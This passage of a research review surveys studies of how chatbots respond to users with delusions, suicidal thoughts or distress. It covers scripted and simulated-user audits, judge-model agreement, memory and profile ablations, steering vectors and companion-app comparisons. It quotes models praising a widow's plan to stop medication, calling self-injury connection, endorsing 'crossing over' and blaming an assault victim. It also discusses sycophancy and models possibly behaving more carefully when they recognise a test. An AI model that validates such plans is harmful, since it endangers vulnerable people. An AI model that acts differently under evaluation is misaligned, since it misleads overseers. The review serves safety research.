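When no delusion was present, rating distress multiplied the odds of a worse harm rating by 0.36. When a delusion was present, it multiplied them by 0.97 (0.36 × 2.69, the statistical model's adjustment for delusions), which is practically no change. These results show that the benefit disappears under a delusion, whereas the abstract states that rating distress "backfires".

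In one exchange, a correct assessment did not keep the model from validating a user's despair. A simulated 61-year-old widow had stopped taking her blood pressure medication and asked the chatbot not to call anyone. In its assessment, Qwen3-30B wrote that she intended to die. With that assessment in its instructions, the model praised her for letting go, calling it "a kind of courage most people never know". The conversation was from the distress-only condition, so such a failure can occur without a delusion.

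Checking for a delusion and writing advice worked best together, which suggests that these models can produce a better reply when something prompts them to. This supports the view that they fail partly by not acting. But the remedy depends on an accurate check, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged a delusion in 62 percent of the distress-only messages. Advice that followed a distress rating rarely helped with the delusion, probably because only 3.7 percent of that advice mentioned anything related to a delusion.

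*The Psychogenic Machine* tests whether models recognize delusions and harmful intentions when users don't state them openly. Its 16 scenarios form eight pairs, each with an explicit version, in which the user states both openly, and an implicit version, in which ordinary-looking requests hide them. The researchers ran all 16 on eight models. In the implicit versions, the models confirmed more delusions, enabled more harm and pointed users to help less often. Across all scenarios, they pointed users to help in 37 percent of the turns where it applied.

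This looks like a failure to recognise danger, though the comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage. The judge model, GPT-4o-mini, received a label for the kind of harm each scenario was leading to, which the models under test didn't have. Some of the responses counted as failures may be reasonable answers to requests that were recognisably dangerous only with the label.

### Four paths through one script

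Chatbots can also recognize a possible mental health problem too late. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, to 15 models. The user first asks whether companies track his data, then suspects that algorithms are steering his friends, colleagues and family, and eventually expresses psychotic ideas. Four psychology students rated how far each reply treated his messages as signs of a possible mental health problem, which the researchers call clinical framing. The researchers found four problematic trajectories.

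| Trajectory | Models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Premature medicalisation | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Clinical framing on day 3, with advice to step away from the chatbot |
| Recognition without safeguarding | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Clinical framing from days 7 and 14, but never any advice to step away |
| Delayed and unstable recognition | GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1 | Clinical framing only from days 21 to 26 |
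| Building on the delusion | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | No clinical framing in 30 days |

The other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, reached clinical framing on days 6 and 5 and mostly kept to it.

The GPT-5.1 result resembles the gap between recognition and action that Aquilina and colleagues describe, but "action" has a narrower meaning here. Once these models had settled on a clinical framing, they gave plenty of recommendations but never told the user to stop or limit his conversations with the chatbot. Sterna and colleagues consider that a serious omission because he had come to rely on the chatbot's judgement. A clinician who checked only whether the reply questioned the belief or pointed to help might pass such a reply.

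Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the opposite risk. By day 3 the user had mentioned stress, advertisements that seemed to match his conversations, and a bad night worrying about surveillance. Many healthy people have had the same thoughts. Haiku was also one of the two safest models in Aquilina and colleagues' study, which was designed so that nearly every sign of trouble was real.

Sterna and colleagues ran the script once per model, so nobody knows how much a second run would differ. The user also becomes more ill with each message, so a model that starts responding differently on day 21 may be reacting to the length of the conversation or to what the user wrote that day.

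### Whether the conversation itself produces the failure

Aquilina and colleagues varied the pace of the conversations by changing how long the user stayed mildly or moderately distressed before the last phase, which always lasted four turns. This made no detectable difference to the average scores.

In a sample of 50 matched pairs, GPT-5.4 marked every reply that accepted the user's premise without challenge. When the conversation included a delusion, models that had accepted the premise for several turns in a row were less likely to point the user to help (a correlation of −0.44). When it didn't, they were slightly more likely to (+0.26). Aquilina and colleagues call the accumulated acceptance "narrative debt" and suggest that it makes later intervention harder. In one conversation, Qwen3-30B told a student who had withdrawn from everyone that this was not isolation but "intention", and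 four turns later it treated his self-injury as a form of connection.

The correlation is weak evidence for this mechanism. It pools all six models, and a model like Claude Haiku 4.5 both challenges premises early and directs users to help later. Differences between models could therefore produce much of the correlation even if earlier replies had no influence on later ones.

In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested five models with a user who believes that reality is a computer simulation, and varied the amount of conversation history. According to 404 Media, they tested the models at the first message, after 50 turns, and with all 116 turns. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini received the worst scores for risk and safety, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. Sterna and colleagues cite the study as showing that accumulated context reveals differences between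 models. If so, a benchmark of single messages would miss some of the differences in safety.

A longer delusional conversation contains more text, more delusional material, and usually more agreement from the chatbot. To separate their effects, researchers could give a model the same final message after four different conversation histories.

| History before the final message | What it adds to the row above |
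|---|---|
| None | – |
| 50 turns on everyday topics | Length |
| 50 turns about the delusion, with replies that question it | Delusional content |
| The same user messages, with replies that affirm the delusion | The chatbot's own agreement |

If the failure rate rose only in the last row, the model would be following its own earlier replies, as the conversation account predicts. A rise in the third row would mean that delusional content alone suppresses the right response, which fits the failure-to-act explanation. Equal rates in all four rows would fit a fixed tendency to agree, as in Chandra and colleagues' equations. The test's weakness is that the histories would be artificial, which is one reason to replay real ones, as Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) do.

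Researchers can't use simulations to separate the effects of preference training from those of earlier training if they compare only finished models, because those models also differ in size, data and other ways. Running Aquilina and colleagues' matched conversations on OLMo 3's published checkpoints would show at which training stage a user's delusion starts to reduce the help the model offers.

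### Fixed scripts and simulated users

A fixed script gives every model the same user messages, so if one model confirms the delusion and another doesn't, the user cannot be the reason. But the model's replies also cannot influence the user. In Sterna and colleagues' script, the man becomes psychotic by day 30 even if the chatbot has calmly explained targeted advertising for a month. In a real conversation, a good early reply might have changed what he wrote next, and a bad one might have made him worse sooner.

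A script also tests only one story, so how models rank on it is not a general measure of their safety. Claude Sonnet 4 was the safest of the eight models on psychosis-bench, with an average confirmation score of 0.26 out of 2, against 1.08 for GPT-4o. But in Sterna and colleagues' study, it was among the four models that never reached a clinical framing, while GPT-4o reached one on day 22. Psychosis-bench is mostly about messianic missions and love affairs with chatbots, whereas Sterna and colleagues' user asks half-plausible questions about technology. The two studies also score different behavior, since a model can question a belief without mentioning mental health.

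An adaptive simulator lets the chatbot's replies affect the simulated user, so researchers can look for a feedback loop. But the simulator is itself a language model with its own tendencies. Aquilina and colleagues chose Qwen partly because the closed models they evaluated often stopped playing the user after a harmful reply and flagged the content instead. A simulator that never drops the role may be too compliant, since real people sometimes get annoyed, change the subject or close the app. In their study, the simulated user's distress also followed a preset schedule, so even a perfect reply could not reduce it.

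Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, let the user's language develop more freely. They took 1,166 Reddit users who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal, and matched them with people who posted about subjects like cooking and engineering. GPT-5-nano read five posts by each person, then wrote in that person's style in 34-turn conversations with GPT-5, Llama-8B or Qwen-8B. The published dataset has 3,500 of these conversations. A classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language.

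The score rose by about 0.02 per turn for the simulated users with a history of such language and fell by about 0.01 for the others. This difference alone doesn't show that the chatbots caused the rise. GPT-5-nano may exaggerate whatever is distinctive about the five posts, and two models that talk for 34 turns may drift further into any topic. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that self-reinforcement between the models could affect the results.

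In their last and more informative experiment, they told the chatbot the current score before each reply and changed nothing else. With all three models, the score then fell by nearly 0.02 per turn instead of rising, so the chatbot's replies must have influenced the course of these conversations. Some of the fall could still come from the chatbot's own wording if its turns count towards the trend.

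It's less clear that the score measures delusion. The researchers trained the classifier to distinguish posts in the two groups of forums, and the first group includes forums for daydreaming and for depersonalisation, the feeling of being detached from oneself. People with depersonalisation usually know that the feeling is not literally true. A conversation could score higher because it dwells on strange experiences, even if the user believes nothing false.

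### What the judges count as a good reply

A judge model has to rate thousands of replies as a careful person would. In Aquilina and colleagues' study, agreement between the judge and the human annotators was 0.73 for confirming delusions, 0.72 for enabling harm and 0.82 for pointing to help, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge was closely related to Qwen3-30B, one of the tested models, and might have rated its replies too favourably, so the researchers repeated the analysis with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. The main results held, although Llama-3.3-70B was also one of the tested models.

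*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) presents seven yes-or-no questions, written with psychologists and psychiatrists, for evaluating replies to people with psychosis. Two human raters answered the questions for 64 replies and settled their disagreements. The best judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an agreement score of 0.75 with the raters' final answers, close to the 0.80 between the two raters themselves. The weakest, Kimi-K2, scored 0.56. A majority vote of three judge models did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

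High agreement between the judge model and human raters only shows that they apply the same rubric in the same way, and the rubrics conflict. Reese and colleagues fault a reply that challenges or questions the delusion at any point, because this could lead the user to look for more evidence. Psychosis-bench gives its best score to replies that push back on the delusion or ground the user in reality. A gentle "What makes you think your neighbours are involved?" could therefore be a fault under Reese and colleagues' rubric but score well on Psychosis-bench. Clinicians disagree about how directly to question a delusion, so better judge models won't resolve the conflict.

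How much of the conversation a judge sees also matters. The psychosis-bench judge read everything up to the reply when it scored confirmation, and Aquilina and colleagues' judge read up to three earlier turns. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, deliberately gave their judge no history. They turned 18 real cases, including cases of depression and suicide, into 2,160 scenarios for four models, and the judge decided that 37 percent of the rated replies made harm more likely. Without the history, though, it could miss that "I think you're ready" endorses a plan from ten messages earlier. Liu, Zheng and colleagues, in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, removed the safety instructions from their 27 conversations before judging, so that the judges could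 not see which instructions a chatbot had received.

Judge errors do the least damage when they are equally common in the conditions under comparison. In that case

measured difference = true difference × (share of failures caught − share of good replies wrongly flagged).

A judge that catches 85 percent of failures and wrongly flags 10 percent of good replies would shrink a true difference of 30 points to 22.5. Error rates that differ between conditions are worse because they can create a difference where none exists. Suppose the true failure rate is 20 percent both with and without a delusion, and the judge still catches 85 percent of failures but wrongly flags 30 percent of good replies when there is a delusion and 10 percent when there isn't. The measured failure rates would be 41 and 25 percent. Researchers should therefore check the judge against humans separately in each condition.

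### From simulated users to real ones

A model may behave differently if a conversation resembles a safety test. Aquilina and colleagues concede that their simulated messages are stylised compared with real chat logs. The simulator had to write two to four short sentences, end each with proper punctuation and mention only one symptom at a time. If the proprietary models recognised this as a test and became more careful, the gap between them and the open-weight models would be smaller in real use. The study did not check for this. Researchers could do so by mixing simulated conversations with real ones and asking each model afterwards which were which. If a model could tell them apart, they could compare its failure rate in the simulated conversations it identified with its rate in those it mistook for real ones. They would also need to test the finished chat products, because tests through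 a developer's interface can leave out a product's memory and standing instructions.

None of these studies measures what happens to a person, so they can't show whether validation would make someone ill or worsen an existing illness. But researchers could test whether simulated users react as real ones do by giving a simulator a real conversation that ends with one of the chatbot's replies, having it write the next message, and comparing that with what the person wrote. If simulated users became more convinced after an affirming reply and real users mostly did not, the feedback loops in these studies would be partly a product of the simulator.

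## Switching memory, profiles, interfaces and internal features on and off

Most researchers test a model through its API, which lets programmers send it text from their own software. People who open ChatGPT get a model inside a product, which may add a system prompt, stored memories, a persona and a voice. Ablation, or switching off one of these additions at a time, can show how often they lead the model to validate delusions or despair when it otherwise wouldn't.

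Researchers can switch off product features, such as memory or a user profile, by changing the text or software around the model. They can also switch off features inside the network by altering the numbers it computes while it writes a reply.

### A profile placed before the question

The largest experiment on product features is part of the Meta study, whose grader considers whether the user's claim deserves agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same 3,298 messages, each written to draw a chatbot into agreeing with a particular invented user. Before each message, they put a one-paragraph profile of the user, a 32,000-token conversation, both, or nothing. The table shows how inappropriate agreement changed compared with the message alone.

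| Text before the message | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| Another person's profile | Little change |
| A personal conversation | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Maths, science and coding questions with answers | −1.45 |
| The user's profile, then the maths, science and coding text | +2.42 |
| The user's profile, then the user's own conversation | +3.53 |

The controls show that extra text alone does not make the models more agreeable, and that not every profile does. But a personal conversation raised agreement even when it was someone else's. The conversation may have set a friendly tone that the models continued, but the experiment didn't test this.

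The user's profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 percentage points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini). Without any added text, the models already agreed inappropriately with about 22 percent of the messages on average, and the profile raised that rate by roughly a third. The user's attitude made a bigger difference, with a rate of 34.2 percent for users who were closed to disagreement and 14.0 percent for those who invited it.

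These figures aren't estimates of the effect on delusions, because the messages ranged from factual errors to opinions about AI. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also expect real-world effects to be smaller, since their invented users state their preferences more clearly than most people do and every message was written to fit its user's profile.

### Memory built from real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real people's conversations instead. For two weeks, 38 American students sent their everyday questions to a study chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, about 90 each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit, where other users had blamed the person who posted. Each conflict ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't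 suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

The models answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation, or with a memory profile that a model had distilled from it. The changes in the table are regression estimates in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the conversation | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
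| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In the first three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from. The information about the student is unlikely to explain this, because the conversation contained it too. But only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information the model has about the user. Giving the models the same instruction with an empty profile would test this.

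Unrelated conversations also raised sycophancy, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. This conflicts with the small decrease that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with neutral text, though the two studies used different models, texts and questions. Llama's figures are the least reliable because it wrote nonsense after many of the long conversations, and the researchers excluded 38 percent of the real conversations and 55 percent of the unrelated ones.

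In a second task, students rated how closely the models' explanations of political topics matched their own views. Giving a model the conversation made its explanations match better only if the model could infer the student's politics from it. If delusions work the same way, memory would be most dangerous once it reveals the delusion itself. Neither study tested that, or the memory systems in commercial chatbots, which companies don't make available through their APIs.

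### The same model in the app and through the API

Researchers can test a commercial product as a whole by typing into it. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in the chat interface and through the API, using API versions that OpenAI describes as matching the models in the app. They tried 14 opening messages with each model in both the interface and the API, producing 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Five of the openings suggested mania or psychosis, five concerned conspiracies, and the other four explored topics such as AI consciousness.

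As in Spiral-Bench, Kimi K2 played the user, a trusting "seeker" who could follow the chatbot into delusional thinking but was not supposed to start it. For the chat interface, research assistants copied every message into ChatGPT by hand. Two research assistants and GPT-5 then graded each reply for four negative and four positive behaviours, rating every instance from 1 to 3. A reply could contain several instances, so totals can be much higher than 3. The table gives the human graders' average scores per reply, with standard errors in parentheses.

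| Behaviour | 4o, chat | 4o, API | 5, chat | 5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 7.40 (1.33) | 12.70 (1.48) | 2.26 (0.42) | 1.95 (0.65) |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 (0.71) | 6.59 (0.84) | 1.06 (0.25) | 1.02 (0.40) |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 (0.25) | 1.98 (0.45) | 0.78 (0.17) | 0.77 (0.26) |
| All positive behaviours | 2.39 (0.72) | 0.29 (0.07) | 3.22 (0.66) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| Pointing to help | 0.81 (0.37) | 0.02 (0.01) | 0.85 (0.27) | 1.50 (0.44) |

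ChatGPT-4o behaved much better in the app than through the API, while ChatGPT-5 did slightly worse in the app. The evidence is stronger for ChatGPT-4o. If the conversations are treated as independent, its 5.3-point gap in negative behaviours is about 2.7 times the standard error, while ChatGPT-5's 0.3-point gap is less than half its standard error and could easily be chance. ChatGPT-5's gap in positive behaviours is larger and suggests a real difference, but it isn't conclusive.

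The graders often disagreed about individual replies. The two human graders' scores correlated at 0.41 across the eight behaviours and 0.52 for the positive and negative totals. Their agreement beyond chance on whether a behaviour was present at all was 0.73 for pointing to help and 0.48 for reinforcing delusions, but only 0.20 for sycophancy. GPT-5's scores correlated better with each human's than the humans' did with each other. The main pattern held whichever grader the researchers used, so the difference between the two ChatGPT-4o settings is more trustworthy than the score of any single reply.

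The ChatGPT-4o result is some evidence against the claim that product features cause the failures, because the product made the model safer. But the researchers used temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next, so they couldn't test memory, the feature critics blame most. They also didn't test voice.

The comparison also can't show which part of the app made its replies safer. The app may use a different system prompt, safety filters or further training. OpenAI has said that it might send sensitive ChatGPT-4o conversations to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that this happens through the API. Some of the safer "ChatGPT-4o" replies in the app could therefore have come from another model. The model behind an API name can also change without notice, so researchers need to test the app and the API at the same time.

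Through the API, ChatGPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated from the start. In the app it began more cautiously, but after about 15 turns the two versions behaved similarly, so whatever had protected app users seems to have worn off. Its referrals to help peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased towards the end. A short test could have made ChatGPT-4o look safe. One research assistant noted that it recommended professional help in the early turns, then began to escalate rapidly after about turn 7.

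### Directions inside the network

Yang and colleagues' sycophancy direction is the difference between a model's average internal activity, or activations, for agreeing and for disagreeing answers. Researchers can calculate a direction *w* for other behaviours in the same way, from replies with and without the behaviour. They can then steer the model by changing its activations *h* while it writes:

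new *h* = *h* + α*w*.

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one suppresses it. To remove the direction completely, researchers subtract however much of *w* the activation contains. With *w* scaled to length 1, that gives

new *h* = *h* − (*h*·*w*)*w*.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues automated the search for "persona vectors". Their method needs only a written description of a trait to extract its vector, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

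Ideally, changing a direction inside a model would reduce its agreement with false claims without affecting its agreement with true ones. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested this on arithmetic and simple facts that the models knew. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers but separated in the middle layers, where the researchers could change either kind with little effect on the other. Praise had its own direction, so suppressing a chatbot's flattery would not necessarily stop it from accepting false claims.

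Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, got a less selective result with Llama-3-8B. He gave the model one side of a question, such as "cats are better than dogs", and asked whether it agreed, then separately did the same with the opposite side. He counted a topic as sycophantic if the model usually agreed with both. Steering reduced agreement on those topics by 89 percent, but it also reduced agreement with established facts, such as the Earth being round, by 14 percent. Buchan had calculated the steering direction from agreement of all kinds, which may explain why his result differed from Vennemeyer and colleagues'. He also found that the model represented sycophantic and factual agreement differently, but his steering could not make use of that difference.

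Sometimes no direction works, as *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports for sycophancy under pushback. Such a failure doesn't rule out an internal cause for the behaviour, because the cause may not be a single direction.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) is the work most relevant to vulnerable users. The researchers had three models play 275 characters, including a consultant, a prophet and a ghost. They defined the Assistant Axis as a model's average activation as its usual assistant minus its average activation in those roles. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end of this axis when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

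To stop this drift, the researchers set a minimum τ for the activation's position along the axis:

new *h* = *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0),

where *v* is the axis, scaled here to length 1. If τ is 5 and the activation is at 2, the formula moves it up by 3. If it is already at 6, nothing changes. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Setting the minimum mitigated this. In two models, the method also cut harmful replies to prompts that exploit role-play by nearly 60 percent, without lowering their scores on tests of ability.

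This is direct evidence that the model's internal state affects such replies, though the suicide example is a single case. It is less clear whether the drift builds up over a conversation. The user's latest message predicted the next reply's position on the axis much better than it predicted the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's earlier position. A user who grows more distressed could therefore cause steady drift even if the model's own earlier replies have little effect on its next one.

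### Why suppression does not reveal the origin

Steering changes a model after training is finished, so it doesn't show which stage of training caused a behavior. If subtracting a direction stops a model from validating delusions, the behavior could still have come from pretraining text, example replies or raters' preferences.

Vectors that were not extracted from examples of sycophancy can also suppress it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used vectors for a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate from Lu and colleagues' collection. On questions in which a user stated a philosophical opinion, the three vectors achieved on average 68 percent of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98 percent in Qwen 3 32B, even though they pointed in almost entirely different directions from it.

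The skeptic vector's success doesn't mean that the model was sycophantic because its training lacked skeptics. In Qwen, even random vectors of the same strength reduced sycophancy on average, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge this and add that different directions may act through the same mechanism later in the network.

To find the origin of a trait, researchers have to look at earlier stages of training. Lu and colleagues steered two base models along the Assistant Axis while the models completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end produced helpful roles, such as therapist and consultant, more often and spiritual roles less often. Some of the assistant's character therefore seems to predate post-training. Researchers can also use persona vectors to flag training examples that are likely to strengthen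 a trait. Retraining the model without those examples would test whether they caused the trait, which steering the finished model cannot do.

### When two features act together

Even a clean ablation can mislead if one feature's effect depends on another. For example, if a chatbot has a memory and a warm persona, researchers could measure how often it affirms a delusion in all four combinations of the two features being on or off.

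| | Neutral persona | Warm persona |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 5% | 9% |
| Memory on | 8% | 30% |

Starting from the plain model, memory alone adds 3 points and warmth alone adds 4, but together they add 25. Researchers who tested each alone would therefore wrongly conclude that neither matters much. Memory might supply details that fit the delusion, and a warm persona would use them to elaborate it, while a neutral one would question them.

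Starting from the full product, switching memory off prevents 21 points of failures and removing the warmth prevents 22. A company that tried only one of these changes would attribute most of the failures to that feature. The two estimates add up to 43 points, although the features caused only 25 in total. The extra effect of the combination is the interaction:

interaction = 30 − 8 − 9 + 5 = 18 points.

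Interactions can also be negative. In the Meta study, the profile raised agreement by 6.97 points on its own but only 1.82 when the user's own conversation followed it. Removing the profile from the combination would therefore show only about a quarter of its effect alone. Removing the conversation would raise agreement by 3.44 points, because the profile would then come directly before the message. The profile's distance from the message probably explains much of its reduced effect, which also fell, to 3.87 points, when neutral text followed the profile. The rest of the reduction may occur because the profile and the conversation contain some of the same information about the user.

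Kirgis and colleagues also found an interaction between the model and the interface. Moving from the API to the app improved ChatGPT-4o considerably but made little difference to ChatGPT-5's negative behaviours, so no single figure describes the interface's effect.

Researchers could run the memory-and-warmth experiment on an open model, with the same delusional messages in all four cells. With failure rates like those in the table, they would need about 100 independent conversations per cell for an 80 percent chance of detecting the interaction. Detecting an interaction half as large would take roughly four times as many. Testing every combination of six features would take 64 cells, so researchers would have to start with the pairs they most suspect.

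They should also vary what the memory contains, as in the proposed test with four conversation histories. If ordinary facts about the user's life were enough to increase failures, the cause would be the memory feature itself, not a delusion or earlier agreement stored in it.

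## Companion role-play apps compared with general-purpose assistants

Outside researchers usually can't switch off one part of a commercial product, so they compare whole products instead. If product choices cause validation failures, apps built for attachment, such as Replika and Character AI, should validate delusions and despair more often than general assistants such as ChatGPT. Companion apps are meant to sustain a social relationship through personalisation, memory and emotionally responsive language, as Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, describe them. They can differ from general assistants in at least six ways at once:

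- the underlying model
- the persona prompt, which makes the chatbot a friend, a partner or a fictional character
- any training to stay in character
- memory, which Replika uses to maintain a shared history with the user
- filters and rules about subjects such as self-harm
- the users' ages and their reasons for chatting

### The same crises put to both kinds of product

In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues tested 25 of the most visited consumer chatbots, 15 companions and 10 general-purpose assistants. One researcher played three teenagers, one with suicidal thoughts, one who had been sexually assaulted and one using drugs, and had one conversation in each role with every chatbot. Two paediatricians rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot each came from.

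| Share of conversations | Companion apps | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response (highest rating) | 22.2% | 83.3% |
| Empathetic response (highest rating) | 42.2% | 93.3% |
| Recognised that the user needed more urgent care | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 11.1% | 73.3% |

Chance can't plausibly explain the gap in appropriate responses. Even if the three conversations with each chatbot were no more informative than one, the gap would be nearly four times its standard error. However, Brewster told Science News (*As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*) that the lack of a comparison with human clinicians makes it difficult to generalize about quality.

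The empathy ratings fit the product explanation badly. If companion apps failed because they were too eager to validate, their replies should have seemed warm but unwise. But the paediatricians also rated them as less empathetic. In the sexual assault scenario, one chatbot replied, "I fear your actions may have attracted unwanted attention." This reply is a serious failure because it blames the user, not because it validates them.

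In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) measured endorsement directly by posing as three troubled teenagers and asking ten bots to support six bad ideas. He pressed each bot for a clear answer. One of the teenagers, a depressed girl, wanted to spend the next month in her bedroom without human contact. Separately, she proposed to "cross over" within a few days and join her AI friends in eternity. A boy with mania wanted to leave school because God had told him to start a street mission.

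| Type of bot | Ideas endorsed |
|---|---|
| General assistants told to act as therapists (ChatGPT, Gemini) | 2 of 12 |
| Four bots built for therapy | 6 of 24 |
| Two therapist characters on Character AI | 4 of 12 |
| Companions (Nomi, Replika) | 8 of 12 |

These figures come from the paper's table of results for each bot. In the paper's text, the companions have one fewer endorsement and the reported total is 19, but both of its tables add up to 20.

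The result supports the product explanation only weakly, because it rests on two companions and one person's scoring. Nine of the ten bots approved of the month in the bedroom, so the problem was not limited to companions. Both companions endorsed the plan to cross over, and one described eternity as "a place where we could be together, free from pain and suffering". Clark doubts that the bots understood crossing over as a euphemism for suicide. If they didn't, they endorsed the plan partly because they didn't recognize what it meant.

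### A larger audit in 2026

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 simulated 20-turn conversations through the products' public interfaces. A model played six suicidal users, from teenagers to an elderly widow. Each user had one version with suicidal thoughts but no plan and another with an explicit plan. A judge model, GPT-5.4, flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs, shaming the user and taking the place of professional care.

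| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps did much worse on average, but Grok, a general assistant, scored about as badly as they did. The four general assistants' scores span 72.5 percentage points, while the gap between the two groups' averages is 49 points. The specific product is therefore a better guide to safety than whether it is a companion app. Grok recognised the crisis in 85 percent of its conversations, so its poor score seems to come more from failing to act than from failing to notice.

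In the companion apps, validation of harmful beliefs accounted for an average of about 2.3 of the 15.1 flags per conversation. Validation flags rose from 1.91 to 2.73 when the user had a suicide plan, but flags for taking the place of professional care rose far more, from 2.02 to 5.77.

The judge model, GPT-5.4, is another reason for caution. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but that doesn't show that GPT-5.4's verdicts on transcripts were accurate. The judge's scores might also be biased towards GPT-5.5, which comes from the same company, although Claude scored even better.

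A good record on suicide may also not extend to delusions. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, companies have concentrated their safety work on detecting suicidal thoughts, and chatbots still miss warning signs of conditions such as mania and psychosis. GPT-5.5's results fit that concern, since its rate of conversations with five or more flags fell from 23.3 percent to 10.0 percent when the simulated user had an explicit plan. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* also describes replies to explicit statements as significantly better than those of earlier models, so the rates Brewster and colleagues found in 2025 may already be out of date.

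### What the chatbots tell real users

Audits, which use invented users, give a clearer picture than real conversations do. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character AI and Replika. The researchers used a model to label each user message and reply, and estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message.

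When users expressed a significant belief about themselves or the world, the three chatbots did not differ detectably in how often they agreed, but Character AI was 7 percentage points more likely than GPT-4.1 to push back, set a boundary or refer the user elsewhere. When users described inner distress, Character AI was 11 points more likely than GPT-4.1 to validate the emotion and 5 points more likely to agree with a belief, whereas GPT-4.1 was 25 points more likely to give advice or practical help.

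So companion apps may validate feelings more without agreeing more with beliefs. But probably few of these beliefs were delusions, and belief messages were the rarest kind in the data, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference. The researchers also excluded role play unconnected with the user's real identity, which removed some of what makes companion apps distinctive.

The conversations also came from different settings. Character AI and Replika users chose which transcripts to donate, while the GPT-4.1 users were volunteers in a four-week experiment. Chu and colleagues therefore describe their results as differences between datasets and settings, not between the platforms alone.

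### Whether companion apps attract more vulnerable people

Researchers wrote the audit messages or had a model write them, so the illnesses of the apps' real users can't directly explain the gaps between companion apps and general-purpose assistants. But if vulnerable people prefer companion apps, those illnesses could still explain why real conversations on them go wrong more often.

*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users who had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. As expected, most Replika users treated the chatbot as a friend and most ChatGPT users treated it as an assistant. The two groups were largely similar in personality and mental health, though Replika users were more depressed and had lower incomes and less education.

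The survey counts against the idea that the two products serve entirely different kinds of people, but it doesn't show that their users are equally vulnerable. Replika users scored higher on all three mental health measures, by 0.37 standard deviations for depression, 0.30 for loneliness and 0.27 for anxiety. Only the difference in depression remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. But a survey of this size would often miss differences smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, which it has an 80 percent chance of detecting even without that correction.

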